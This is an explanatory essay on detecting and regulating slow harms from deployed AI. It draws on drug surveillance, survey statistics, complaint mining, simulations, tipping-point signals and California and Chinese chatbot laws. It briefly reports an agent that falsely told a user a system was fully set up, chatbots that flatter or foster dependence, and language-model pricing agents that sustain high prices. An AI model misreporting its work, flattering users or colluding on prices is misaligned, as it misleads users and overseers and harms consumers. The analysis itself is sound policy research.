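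Something besides rofecoxib probably also raised heart-attack admissions, which were 18.5% higher while the drug was on sale. Rofecoxib raised an individual's risk about 1.9 times in the placebo-controlled trial, so to cause that increase alone, about a fifth of the people at risk would have had to be taking it. In 2001, the peak year, US pharmacies dispensed about 52 million prescriptions for rofecoxib and a related drug, celecoxib. If each lasted a month, that was enough for about 4.4 million people at a time, in a country of about 285 million. Even if most of them were old, they were probably too few to account for the whole increase. Investigators can spot a possible harm quickly from totals like these, but they need individual records to explain it.

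Finding the harm did not guarantee a response. David Graham, a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), led a study of 1.39 million patients' records that found high doses of rofecoxib (Vioxx) tripled the risk of heart attacks and sudden cardiac death. KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says* reports that Senator Chuck Grassley accused FDA officials of silencing Graham several weeks before the drug's withdrawal.

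### What Sentinel adds to voluntary reports

In 2007, Congress ordered the FDA to build an active system for monitoring drug risks. After a pilot, the full Sentinel System opened in 2016, according to the FDA. Insurers and other data partners convert their records into a common format but keep them on their own computers. When the FDA has a question, such as whether people who start one drug get more serious infections than people who start another, Sentinel sends every partner the same program. Each partner runs it and returns only summary results, which Sentinel combines. By April 2024, the database covered 128.7 million people for whom it was still receiving new data, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025). The FDA plans to move to a central platform.

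Sentinel can therefore count people who took a drug without any trouble, compare them with users of other drugs, and include illnesses that no doctor thought to blame on a drug. Voluntary reports allow none of this, and they also miss many mild problems. *Active monitoring vs. spontaneous reporting of antineoplastic drug–related adverse drug reactions*, a Chinese hospital study of cancer drugs, found 160 reactions through active monitoring and 50 through voluntary reports over the same period. The counts were close for severe reactions (20 and 15) but far apart for mild ones (95 and 15).

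Most of Sentinel's work starts with a suspicion raised elsewhere. For example, the FDA read a published case of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low on a beta-blocker. It used Sentinel to measure how often this happened in children on such drugs, then approved a new warning on the label. From 2022 to 2024, the FDA concluded from 17 studies, partly on Sentinel's evidence, that it did not need to act. Such conclusions are also useful because they let the agency stop worrying about false alarms.

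Sentinel can also screen a drug for unexpected problems. The FDA had done this for eight products by December 2025, according to its minutes of a meeting with industry, *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025). The Sentinel Operations Center describes two statistically significant alerts, both of which the FDA closed after a preliminary review. Open-ended screening is still far less productive than investigating a suspected problem.

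The data are also slow and incomplete. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2023) explains that most partners update their records every 3 to 12 months. Insurance claims often lack clinical detail, and for some illnesses nobody has validated a way to identify cases from billing codes.

AI has no equivalent of the insurance file, which holds a person's prescriptions and hospital stays together. Regulators could still copy Sentinel's method, in which data holders run a query on their own records. For example, each company could run the same program on its logs to count the users whose night-time use had doubled in three months, and return only the totals. The totals would be comparable and no conversation would leave the company, but the totals would not show whether those users had lost touch with their friends.

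The case-crossover design would be hard to apply to these harms. It works best for a sudden illness and an exposure that comes and goes. A slow loss of friends has no clear date, and someone who talks to a chatbot every day has no recent period without it for comparison.

### Surveys and panels

Researchers who want to study slow harm from AI therefore need to combine several methods. The times in this table are rough.

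| Method | What it can detect | How soon | What biases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prevalence survey | A change in how common a problem is | Weeks for each round, and several rounds for a trend | People who refuse to answer; poor memory or embarrassment; changes in wording |
| Panel | Changes in the same people, and whether heavier use came first | As long as the harm takes to develop, often a year or more | Harmed people who drop out; questions that change behaviour |
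| Staggered roll-out | The effect of one product or feature | Weeks or months, until everyone has it | Early and late groups that differ; effects that spread between groups |
| Analysis of public complaints | New problems that people notice and can describe | Days or weeks | Who chooses to post; publicity; classification errors |
| Simulation of agent populations | Ways in which interaction could go wrong | Hours or days, even before release | Wrong assumptions about agents, people or markets |

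A *prevalence survey* measures what share of a population has a problem at one time. To follow a trend, researchers ask a new random sample the same questions every few months. The sample should include people who don't use AI, since a problem such as loneliness might be rising among everyone. But each round reaches different people, so a series of surveys cannot show who changed or why.

A *panel* follows the same people over time. If those who use a companion app heavily in March have become lonelier by June, while those who were lonely in March have not increased their use, the app is a more plausible cause than if use and loneliness had been measured only once. This would still not prove that the app was the cause, because a divorce in February could lead to heavy use in March and loneliness in June. Li and colleagues point out that a long record of conversations does not replace a panel,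 since it leaves out other sources of advice and events in the user's life.

A panel underestimates harm when the people who are harmed drop out more often than everyone else. Suppose a panel starts with 1,000 users and 20 of them (2%) develop a severe problem. If half of those 20 drop out, along with a tenth of everyone else, the researchers will find 10 cases among the remaining 892 people (1.1%). They can reduce this bias by contacting people who leave or by checking outcomes in health records, if participants agreed to that at the start.

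### How many people a study needs

Even an unbiased study can be too small. Suppose 2.0% of people have some bad outcome in a year without a new AI product and 2.2% have it with the product. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80% *power*. They also accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

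n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.020 and p₂ = 0.022:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0215) / 0.002² ≈ 80,000

The study would need about 160,000 people in total, followed for a year. If 30% dropped out, it would have to recruit nearly 230,000. Yet if 100 million people used the product, the same rise of 0.2 percentage points would mean 200,000 extra cases a year, and almost no ordinary study would be large enough to detect it.

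Halving the difference between the two rates roughly quadruples the number of people needed, because the formula squares that difference. Detecting a rise from 2.0% to 2.1% would take about 315,000 people in each group. The MIT and OpenAI trial of chatbot use had about 980 people in total. Two groups of 490 could reliably detect a rise from 2% only if the rate went above 5%. A trial of that size could therefore find "no significant difference" even if the rate of severe harm had doubled from 2% to 4%.

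Researchers need fewer people if they measure a score instead of counting severe cases. About 1,600 people in each group would be enough to detect a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation on a loneliness scale. But a few people could become much worse without moving the average that far. Routine data avoid much of the cost of recruitment, and Sentinel can study rare outcomes partly because insurers have already collected records for millions of people. But if users and non-users differ for reasons other than their use, a larger database will make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

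### Roll-outs as natural experiments

Companies rarely release a feature to everyone on the same day, which gives researchers a comparison group at little cost. Suppose a companion app adds long-term memory in one region in January and in another in July. Between December and June, the share of users who saw no friends in the past week rises from 10% to 13% in the first region and from 11% to 12% in the second. The estimated effect of the feature is:

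(13 − 10) − (12 − 11) = 2 percentage points

Subtracting the second region's change removes the effect of anything that changed both regions equally, such as winter weather, and accounts for their different starting levels. The calculation is valid only if the two regions would have changed by the same amount without the feature. Researchers can check whether they changed by similar amounts in earlier years, but that does not prove they would have continued to. If the company launched first where use was already growing fastest, the comparison would be misleading.

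The German petrol study relied on a similar difference in timing, but its researchers had to infer the adoption dates. An AI company knows when each user received an update. It could also choose by lottery who gets a feature first, which would make the groups comparable from the start.

A comparison can detect slow harm only if it runs long enough. The one in the example ends in July, so it would miss an effect that takes two years to appear. A company could withhold the feature from a small, randomly chosen group for longer, although this becomes hard to defend if the feature turns out to help people.

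Agents are also harder to study because they affect one another. If half the sellers in a market receive a new pricing agent, the other half will respond to its prices, and both groups may charge more. A comparison between them would then show little or no effect. Researchers would have to introduce the agent in whole markets and compare those with markets without it. They would then have perhaps 50 markets to compare instead of 50,000 sellers, and far less statistical power.

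### Sorting complaints on social media

People often describe problems online that they would never report to a regulator. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, built a system to find and sort such accounts on Reddit. The team, from Google and the University of Edinburgh, identified the 1,000 communities with the highest share of posts about AI harm and collected 5.7 million of their posts from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, kept 575,000 posts that seemed to describe a harm or serious worry. It summarised each post, drew up 12 categories of harm with 47 subcategories without starting from an existing list, and then assigned the posts to them.

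Rowe and colleagues checked the filter by hand on 50 posts it had kept and 50 it had rejected. Of the kept posts, 35 were about AI harm, a *precision* of 70%. If that rate holds throughout, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts are not about AI harm. The researchers accepted this because they wanted the filter to miss as few relevant posts as possible, and they report that it found 97% of the relevant posts in the sample, a measure called *recall*.

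That recall figure is probably too high for the full collection. The filter had wrongly rejected one of the 50 discarded posts in the test, or 2%, but the full collection had about nine discarded posts for every one kept. If 2% of the roughly 5.1 million discarded posts were relevant, the filter missed about 100,000 and found about 400,000, for a recall of around 80%. One post is too few for an exact figure, but the calculation shows why a test on equal numbers of kept and rejected posts can overstate a filter's recall.

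People also found it difficult to sort the posts into categories. Two researchers agreed on only 72% of the 60 posts they checked. After settling their differences, they judged 89.2% of the model's labels correct.

User frustration was the largest category, with 45% of posts, and much of it was routine complaints about the product. False or inaccurate answers accounted for 16% and psychological distress for 14%, and a post could be in several categories. Some subcategories described problems missing from the expert-made list used for comparison, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion, or the burden on staff when an employer adopts AI too early. But the system largely missed broad social harms. It fully covered 13 of the 24 risks on the expert list, partly covered 8, and did not cover 3, including the concentration of power.

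The timing of complaints varied too. Posts about privacy and security problems with agents rose steeply in early 2026, when OpenClaw and similar tools were spreading. Complaints about premature adoption at work grew steadily, and grief over lost companions came in bursts. Some users discovered failures only by chance. An agent repeatedly told one user that a system was fully set up, but when the user tested it, part of it did not exist.

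These trends should be read with some caution. Rowe and colleagues chose the communities by their share of harm posts in May and June 2026, then looked back over 18 months. A community where complaints had peaked in 2025 and died down was less likely to be chosen, so the sample is skewed towards problems that were still growing at the end. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and some posts on such platforms are now written by AI. Rowe and colleagues treat the posts as partial and noisy signals, not as a measure of how common each harm is. Monitoring posts is most useful for finding questions to include in a survey, because it can pick up a new kind of complaint within weeks.

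### Simulating populations of agents

Simulations can reveal potential harm before anyone suffers it. The pricing and fishing experiments with language models revealed failures that tests of single agents would have missed. An oversight body could routinely run similar experiments and repeat them whenever a developer releases a new model or many firms switch to the same one. A travel marketplace, for instance, could put a thousand copies of an updated booking agent into a simulated city and see whether restaurants fill up with bookings that the agents later cancel.

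Simulations can also test other monitoring methods, because researchers know which simulated sellers are colluding and nobody has such a list for a real market. Researchers could make ten of 100 simulated sellers coordinate their prices, then give analysts the sales data without saying which sellers coordinated. If the analysts cannot find the ten, they would probably miss real collusion of the same kind.

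A simulation's results depend heavily on its set-up, as they did in Bichler and colleagues' pricing experiments. It might therefore show behavior that no company's agents would engage in, or miss behavior that already occurs. One way to check a simulation is to test whether it reproduces last month's real prices or cancellations from the conditions at the time. Simulated people are a weaker substitute. Researchers can have a language model play a lonely user for six months to see whether an assistant grows more flattering, but this won't show them whether a person would become lonelier.

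### Warning signs before a tipping point

Some systems change gradually and then tip suddenly into a different state. Ecologists and climate scientists look for statistical signs that a system is close to such a *tipping point*, and the same mathematics could apply to networks of agents.

Suppose assistants book more restaurant tables than their users need and cancel most of them. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and the assistants respond to that by making even more spare bookings. Let x(t) be the number of cancellations above or below normal on day t:

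x(t+1) = λx(t) + noise

The noise stands for random daily events, such as bad weather, and its variance is σ². The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of a disturbance that remains the next day. If λ is 0.5, then 100 extra cancellations today lead to 50 extra tomorrow and about 3 five days from now. If the feedback strengthens and λ rises to 0.9, about 59 remain after five days. When λ reaches 1, disturbances no longer die out.

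Slower recovery makes the daily figures swing more widely, because new shocks arrive before the old ones have faded. Each day's variance, V, is λ² times the previous day's plus the variance of the noise. When it has settled, V = λ²V + σ², which gives:

V = σ² / (1 − λ²)

When λ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance rises from 1.33σ² to 5.26σ². The typical swing, which is the square root of the variance, roughly doubles even though the random events are no larger. The *autocorrelation*, which measures how closely each day resembles the one before, equals λ in this model, so it also rises from 0.5 to 0.9. An observer could notice both changes while the average number of cancellations stayed the same.

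Variance and autocorrelation rise before a tipping point if the system approaches it slowly and recovers from disturbances more and more slowly as it gets closer. The random shocks must also stay about the same size, and the measurements must be frequent enough to capture the recovery. Monthly figures would be too infrequent in the restaurant example. Even at λ = 0.9, only 4% of a disturbance remains after 30 days, so each month's figure would be almost uncorrelated with the last.

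The signs can also appear when no tipping point is near. If random events become twice as large, the variance quadruples although λ has not changed. Checking autocorrelation as well would reveal this false alarm, unless the events last several days, as a holiday or a news story might. A steady upward trend also raises the autocorrelation unless the analyst removes the trend first. λ may also rise to 0.9 and stay there without reaching a tipping point.

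In other cases a system tips without warning. One large shock can push it past its tipping point while λ is still low. Agents that follow a fixed rule may show no slowing beforehand. If millions of assistants move their owners' savings once another bank pays half a percentage point more, deposits could look stable until the day that happens. Short records also make λ hard to estimate. With 24 observations and a true λ of 0.5, an estimate could easily fall anywhere between about 0.15 and 0.85. And many slow harms, such as a steady rise in petrol margins, may have no tipping point.

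The formula therefore does not show that these statistics would work on AI systems. Mengesha and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no validated methods existed for monitoring AI after deployment. That would mean this method had not been validated either, though individual trials may have taken place. The fishing simulations would be a reasonable place to test the statistics, because some runs ended in collapse and others did not. Researchers could check how often variance and autocorrelation rose before a collapse and how often they rose in runs where the fish survived. They would need a stock that declines slowly, since a lake that empties in three months gives too few measurements to estimate either one.

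## When to act on weak evidence, and with what measures

Surveys, follow-up studies and statistical signals rarely prove a gradual harm early enough to prevent most of it. Oversight bodies usually have to act without proof, and they can use a simple rule from decision theory to decide how likely the harm must be to justify acting.

Let p be the probability that the harm is real. If it is, acting brings a net benefit B, which is the harm prevented minus the cost of the measure. If the alarm is false, acting costs C. On average, acting does more good than harm when

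p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C)

With B = 9 and C = 1, a probability above 10% is enough to justify acting. If an agency acted on ten alarms and one was real, it would gain 9 from that one and lose 1 on each of the others, so it would break even. If each alarm had a 15% chance of being real, the agency would be wrong 17 times out of 20 on average and still do more good than harm.

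An agency that can wait for better evidence may need a stronger case for acting now than one that must choose between acting now and never acting. Suppose a study due in a year will settle whether a companion app's memory feature isolates its users. Let p be the probability that it does, L the benefit lost by waiting for the study if it does, and C the loss from acting now if it doesn't. Acting now beats waiting when p is above C / (L + C). Suppose C is 1. If users recover soon after the company turns the feature off, L might be only 1, and the threshold is 50%. If friends lost during the year never come back, L might be close to 9, and the threshold is near 10%. Irreversible harm therefore justifies action on weaker evidence than reversible harm of the same size.

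Expected growth in a product's use lowers the threshold for acting only if the agency would discover a mistaken restriction and lift it before the growth happens. Suppose four times as many people will use the feature before the agency gets another chance to act. B rises from 9 to 36, but C also rises from 1 to 4, because a mistaken restriction would deprive four times as many people of something useful. The threshold therefore stays at 10%. If the agency would lift a mistaken restriction before the growth, C stays at 1 and the threshold falls to under 3%. The case for acting early on a fast-growing product is strongest when the deployment would be hard to undo but the restriction would be easy to lift. Markets and institutions often make deployment hard to undo. Paz argues that once dominant firms and routines are established, the timing of regulation matters as much as its content.

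A measure can pass the threshold and still be worse than another available measure. Suppose a usage limit has B = 9 and C = 1, while withdrawing the product has B = 12 and C = 8. Withdrawal is better than doing nothing when p is above 40%, but better than the usage limit only when p is above 70%.

Nobody can quantify B and C this precisely for friendship or trust, and a measure may benefit some people while burdening others. The formula is more useful for identifying why people disagree. Two officials who both put the probability at 20% may still disagree because one thinks a mistaken limit would be a minor nuisance and the other thinks it would take away some people's only company at night.

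### Precaution and its victims

The best-known case for acting early is *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, two volumes of case histories published by the European Environment Agency in 2001 and 2013. In the asbestos case, a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported harm to workers' health in 1898, and the United Kingdom completed its ban in 1999. The 2001 volume cites a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims and €19 billion in building and compensation costs.

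The agency concluded that governments had often demanded too much proof. A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is a serious wrong, but the agency thought reasonable grounds for concern could be enough for a widespread and irreversible hazard. It also wanted officials to look for blind spots in the science and to weigh the pros and cons of inaction as well as action.

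Case histories of ignored warnings are a biased sample because people rarely write up warnings that came to nothing. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner addressed this bias in the 2013 volume by examining 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They judged only four to be genuine false alarms. In many of the others, the risk was real or still uncertain, or nobody had regulated it. This is evidence against the claim that regulators constantly overreact, but Hansen and Tickner had no way to count useful products that companies never developed because they expected a ban.

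One of the four genuine false alarms led to harm. In 1976, the US government feared a swine flu pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine caused Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, in about one recipient in 100,000, or roughly 400 people. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strict precautionary principle, which forbids anything that might do serious harm, is self-defeating because it would often forbid the precaution too.

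Arbel, Tokson and Lin make a similar argument about AI in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that because neither the costs nor the benefits of AI can be known with certainty, governments should take a precautionary approach and regulate the technology itself as well as its uses. They give the benefits equal consideration, but think that without guardrails these may never materialise or may go only to a few people. Their argument covers risks as severe as human extinction, so it only weakly supports any particular rule about, say, booking agents.

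The European Environment Agency's version is compatible with the threshold formula, and much of the practical dispute is therefore about who must produce the evidence. Requiring a company to prove that its product causes no slow harm would often amount to a ban, because detecting a small rise in a rare outcome can take a study of more than 100,000 people. Requiring the company to hand over its data and pay for independent research is easier to justify, since it often holds the only records.

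### Tolerances for harm that never stops

An agency that sets its threshold only after an alarm will face pressure to move it. Financial regulators reduce this problem by having firms decide in advance how much disruption is too much.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* (2022) explains how this works for the British banks and insurers it supervises. Each firm lists the services whose failure could threaten its own soundness, its policyholders or, for some firms, the country's financial stability. For each service it sets an *impact tolerance*, the most disruption it could accept. A bank might decide that its payment service must never be down for more than 24 hours. The tolerance must include a length of time, and the firm can add other measures, such as the number of payments affected. The firm must then show that it could stay within the limit in a severe but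 plausible scenario, and fix any weakness that would prevent this. The Authority will not usually accept a complicated business model as an excuse for failing to do so.

British rules require firms to assume that a disruption will happen, whatever its cause or probability. The same approach helps with slow harms, because an agency can decide what share of isolated users is unacceptable before anyone has proved the cause. But the rules also require firms to ignore how often disruptions occur and to set a time limit for a single disruption. That limit can't be applied to a service that harms some of its users every day, because there is no single disruption to time.

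*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) proposes that tolerances cover correctness as well as availability, because AI systems in finance tend to get worse gradually instead of going offline. Each firm would set a point at which it treats a deteriorating model as having failed. This would catch a credit model that slowly becomes less accurate, but it could miss a companion app that flatters its users, because the app may be working as well as it ever did.

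Gomez and colleagues extend the idea to standing conditions, drawing also on the way financial firms compare fraud losses with a baseline. They propose that companies first agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously instead of publishing occasional research, and only then set tolerances. A breach could be a sudden spike, a sustained rise or the crossing of a fixed level. The order matters because without shared categories and data, each developer would in effect choose its own baseline.

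A baseline has a drawback even if everyone shares it. If 5% of users are already badly dependent when measurement begins, an alarm that responds only to increases will treat 5% as normal. A tolerance for a slow harm therefore needs a fixed ceiling as well as a limit on change. Here is an invented example for a companion service:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Metric | The share of active adult users who say they have tried and failed to cut down and now see friends less than they did three months ago. An independent body surveys 10,000 randomly chosen users and a matched group of non-users |
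| Level | 2% of all users, with a separate limit for people who live alone; or a rise of half a percentage point in a year |
| Review period | Every quarter for the metric, and every two years for the level |
| Required response | After one breach, the company hands over its usage data and explains the result within 30 days. After two in a row, it turns off the most suspect feature for a random half of users. If those users improve, it turns the feature off for everyone by default |

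Chance alone would cause some breaches. If exactly 2% of users have the problem and everyone selected replies, about half of surveys will show more than 2%. The agency could instead require a response only when a survey shows 2.3% or more. A service at exactly 2% would then trigger a false alarm in about 1.6% of quarters, and a service at 2.5% would be correctly flagged in about 90% of them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that organisations set and document their tolerance for both kinds of error.

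Applying the measure in the last row to a random half of users protects that half immediately. It also tests whether the feature causes the isolation, since a breach shows only that isolation is common among the app's users. The other half stay exposed during the test, so this approach would be hard to defend if the suspected harm were suicide.

### Who sets the level, and how companies could game it

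British banks mostly set their own impact tolerances, which is acceptable partly because a long outage would hurt the bank too. A company that sells AI companions may earn more when its users become dependent, so it has a reason to choose a lenient limit. The British system also offers a precedent for limits set from outside, since the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee can set an impact tolerance when a failure would affect the whole financial system.

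Statisticians can estimate how reliably a survey would detect a rate of 2%, but their methods don't determine whether that rate is acceptable. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds contain value judgements, and add that they give more weight to harms that are easy to count, such as deaths and property damage, than to diffuse ones, which may fall mostly on marginalised groups. A legislature, or a regulator that answers to one, has a better claim to decide what rate is acceptable than a company or a panel of engineers. It could consult users, who may value the service more than officials expect.

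Companies will try to improve any number that has consequences for them. Suppose 20,000 of an app's million users, or 2%, exceed the dependence measure. If a free trial attracts another million people who hardly use the app, the rate falls to 1%, but the same 20,000 people are no better off. A company could also split one app into smaller ones, or train its chatbot to avoid the phrases that a monitoring program flags. Paz expects such responses to any rule built on fixed categories, and warns that harm may move to places where nobody is measuring.

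The agency can prevent some of this by limiting the number of affected people as well as the rate, running the survey itself, and keeping a second measure secret from companies. A company can't fairly be punished for breaching a limit that nobody told it about, so the agency would have to use the secret measure only to decide where to investigate.

### Measures from light to heavy

An *information request* imposes little burden if the alarm is false, so a probability of a few percent may justify one. The response also informs the next decision. *Warnings* impose only slightly more burden, but they help only people who can act on them. A driver who learns that software sets local petrol prices still has to buy petrol, and someone who depends on a companion app may easily dismiss its warning.

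*Periodic reporting* makes a trend visible if companies use the same definitions and include data on exposure. An *independent investigation* can check what a company left out, and is worth the extra expense when the company's figures disagree with surveys or complaints.

*Design changes* act on the suspected mechanism for everyone at once, without anyone having to identify individual victims. A restaurant-booking site could charge agents a small deposit for each table. Since 2011, Austria has allowed petrol stations to raise prices only once a day, though they can cut them at any time. Such a rule applies to both human managers and pricing software, and requires no proof of collusion. But officials may misunderstand the mechanism. Station managers who can't reverse a price cut until the next day may be less willing to make one.

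A *slower roll-out* limits exposure while evidence comes in. A company might offer a feature in two regions and expand only after a year of acceptable survey results. People elsewhere would go without any benefit for that year, but they would serve as a comparison group.

*Halts* stop activity briefly when something moves too fast. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes near the end of the day. A similar pause could help if millions of assistants began moving deposits at once. The threshold has to be chosen carefully, because traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts. China suspended its stock-market circuit breaker in January 2016, four days after introducing it, when it seemed to have had this effect. A short pause does little against harms that build slowly, such as dependence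 or rising margins.

*Withdrawal* prevents the most harm if the alarm is real and does the most damage if it is false. Patients who stopped taking rofecoxib could use another painkiller, but a person who loses an AI companion may grieve for it or move to an unregulated one. The Prudential Regulation Authority accepts that continuing a service can do more damage than suspending it, for instance when a firm can't trust its data. A time limit can reduce the harm from a mistaken ban, since the ban ends unless someone renews it.

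Abraham and colleagues would match the measure to how far a harm has developed, using early-warning monitoring and controlled trials at first, and audits, mandatory reporting and recertification later. That is a sensible default, but an irreversible harm may need the heavier measures while it is still rare.

### Companion chatbots in California

California has moved from lighter measures to heavier ones within a year. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law requiring platforms to remind users they are talking to a chatbot. Hours later, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026), he vetoed a bill that would have kept chatbots from anyone under 18 unless companies could ensure the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations.

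California's 2025 law, SB 243, is in force, and its first annual reports are due from July 2027. AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) reproduces the text, which requires operators to report how many times they referred users to crisis services and their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The state will publish the data. The law allows nothing else in the report, so there will be no measure of exposure, and a rise in referrals will be hard to interpret. An earlier draft, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, would have required operators to count how often users showed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. The second count would have provided more information about the product.

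In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents have sued OpenAI. The company supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires several default settings for children that only a parent can change:

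- The chatbot does not carry memories from one conversation to the next, with some exceptions from the age of 16.
- It sends no push notifications.
- A session lasts at most one hour, and total use at most two hours a day.

Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from flattering a child excessively, encouraging emotional reliance or discouraging breaks. These rules target the suspected causes of slow harm, and a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that any particular child became dependent.

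The legislature did this on incomplete evidence. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that many studies pointed to the addictive nature of these chatbots and called for more research and guardrails. A supporter quoted by the Office of Senator Steve Padilla had argued for the 2025 law by comparing companion chatbots to social media, saying they seem at least as addictive. That analogy can justify a light or reversible measure, but it is weak evidence for setting the limit at exactly two hours. Industry groups told the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee that SB 1119 was too prescriptive and would cost start-ups disproportionately.

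Several features of the law are poorly suited to slow harms. An operator must assess the risks before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, so a product that stays the same needs no new assessment even if its users change. The assessment has to cover psychological harms only if they are severe. The two-hour limit applies to each operator separately, so a child who reaches it can continue on another operator's app. Independent audits, the first of which is due by 2029, might find some of these problems. But operators with revenue under $500 million, which probably include the makers of many specialised companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

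The law's timing also appears to leave a gap. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but that most of its requirements start on 1 July. It also deletes SB 243's special protections for minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break, and gives no later date for the deletion. Read literally, the law leaves California with neither the old reminders nor the new time limits for the first half of 2027.

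Other laws in the same package are stricter. SB 867 imposes a four-year ban on making and selling toys for children under 16 that contain companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. Another law keeps feeds and other addictive features from under-16s on social media. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called that law "a massive privacy and free speech nightmare", according to The Standard's *California enacts new curbs on social media for children*.

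### China's rules for human-like services

China's interim rules on AI services that simulate human personality and interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that five government agencies issued the rules and that their aims include national security and individual rights. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* links them to worries about emotional dependence and manipulation, particularly among minors and older people.

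Providers must assess safety and report to the provincial internet regulator before launch. They must do so again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The second trigger suits slow harm better than California's because it depends on the number of users and can apply even if the product hasn't changed. It would still miss effects that appear only three years after a service passes the threshold, unless another duty applied.

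Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services* classes one article of the rules as a continuing duty to monitor performance. Another article prohibits certain services, and a third requires a convenient way for users to leave. The rules are too new to know whether they reduce dependence. Both governments could learn more by surveying users before and after each duty takes effect, and California still has time to collect baseline data before July 2027.

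### Who can change the outcome

Both governments place most duties on the company that offers the chatbot to the public. That works when one service is clearly responsible, but in an agent network, every participant may be able to show that its own agent behaved properly.

An order to change something doesn't have to depend on fault. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that the law should often place the cost of accidents on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. When harm comes from interacting agents, that party may not own any of them.

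| Party | What it can change | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training that makes a model flattering, or too ready to cooperate with rivals, in every product built on it | It may not know how customers use the model, and can't recall open-weight copies |
| Deployer | Instructions, memory, tools and usage limits | It doesn't control the agents that its own agent meets |
| Platform | Identity checks, posting limits and rules for taking part | Users and agents can move elsewhere |
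| Market operator | Deposits, the speed of trading and the publication of prices | It may earn more when agents are more active |

Moltbook's operator could cap the activity of every new account, which no owner of a single agent could do. When a fault appears wherever a particular model is used, the model's developer is a better target than the platform operator. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask developers of general-purpose models to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

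Several regulators may be able to act on the same system. In March 2026, four British regulators published a joint paper on agents. A single retail assistant could concern all four by raising questions of data protection, financial regulation, online safety and competition. A law firm reviewing the paper on Mondaq criticised it for calling existing rules adequate while describing harms those rules weren't written for. The firm concluded that contracts would have to assign much of the responsibility. Contracts can divide losses between a supplier and its customer, but they don't help a diner who can't get a table because other people's agents have booked them all.

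### Paying for joint harm

To award compensation, a court normally has to find somebody liable. Under *joint and several liability*, a victim can claim the whole loss from any one of the parties responsible for it, and that party can then seek contributions from the others. Suppose an app company and its model supplier together cause €90,000 of harm to a user, and the app company goes bankrupt. The user can still collect the full €90,000 from the supplier. If each company owed only its own share, and the supplier's was a third, the user would get €30,000. The objection is that a rich company may pay mostly for someone else's conduct, and may therefore refuse to supply small firms.

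The EU's revised Product Liability Directive takes this approach to defective products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers medically recognised psychological harm, so loneliness without a diagnosis would probably not count. It also doesn't compensate people merely for paying too much. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, but victims have up to 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

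Sometimes victims can't tell which company harmed them. Women whose mothers had taken DES, a synthetic hormone, while pregnant often developed illnesses decades later and couldn't identify the manufacturer. In 1980, California's Supreme Court let them recover damages from several makers in proportion to each one's market share. That was reasonable because the makers sold essentially the same drug. AI assistants differ more, so market share would be a poor measure of how much each had contributed to something like a general loss of people's confidence in their own judgement.

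Under California's new chatbot law, prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each child if it was intentional. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could therefore cost $50 million, even if no single child's loss would be worth a lawsuit. But these penalties apply only if there is a violation. Joint liability has the same limit, because it divides responsibility among parties that are already liable and can't make two lawful acts unlawful.

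### Prices that rise without an agreement

This limit matters most for pricing agents, because tacit collusion usually breaks no law. A practical reason, as the American lawyer Donald Turner argued in 1962, is that a court could hardly order a firm to ignore its rivals' likely reactions, since any sensible firm considers them.

Software weakens Turner's argument, because a court can order a company to remove rivals' prices from a program's inputs. The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed banning pricing algorithms that punish rivals for price cuts, and identifying them by feeding algorithms data and observing their responses. The test would work best on a fixed program. Language-model agents are so sensitive to their set-up that an agent might pass in a laboratory and still keep prices high in a market. An ordinary price-matching policy, on the other hand, might fail the test.

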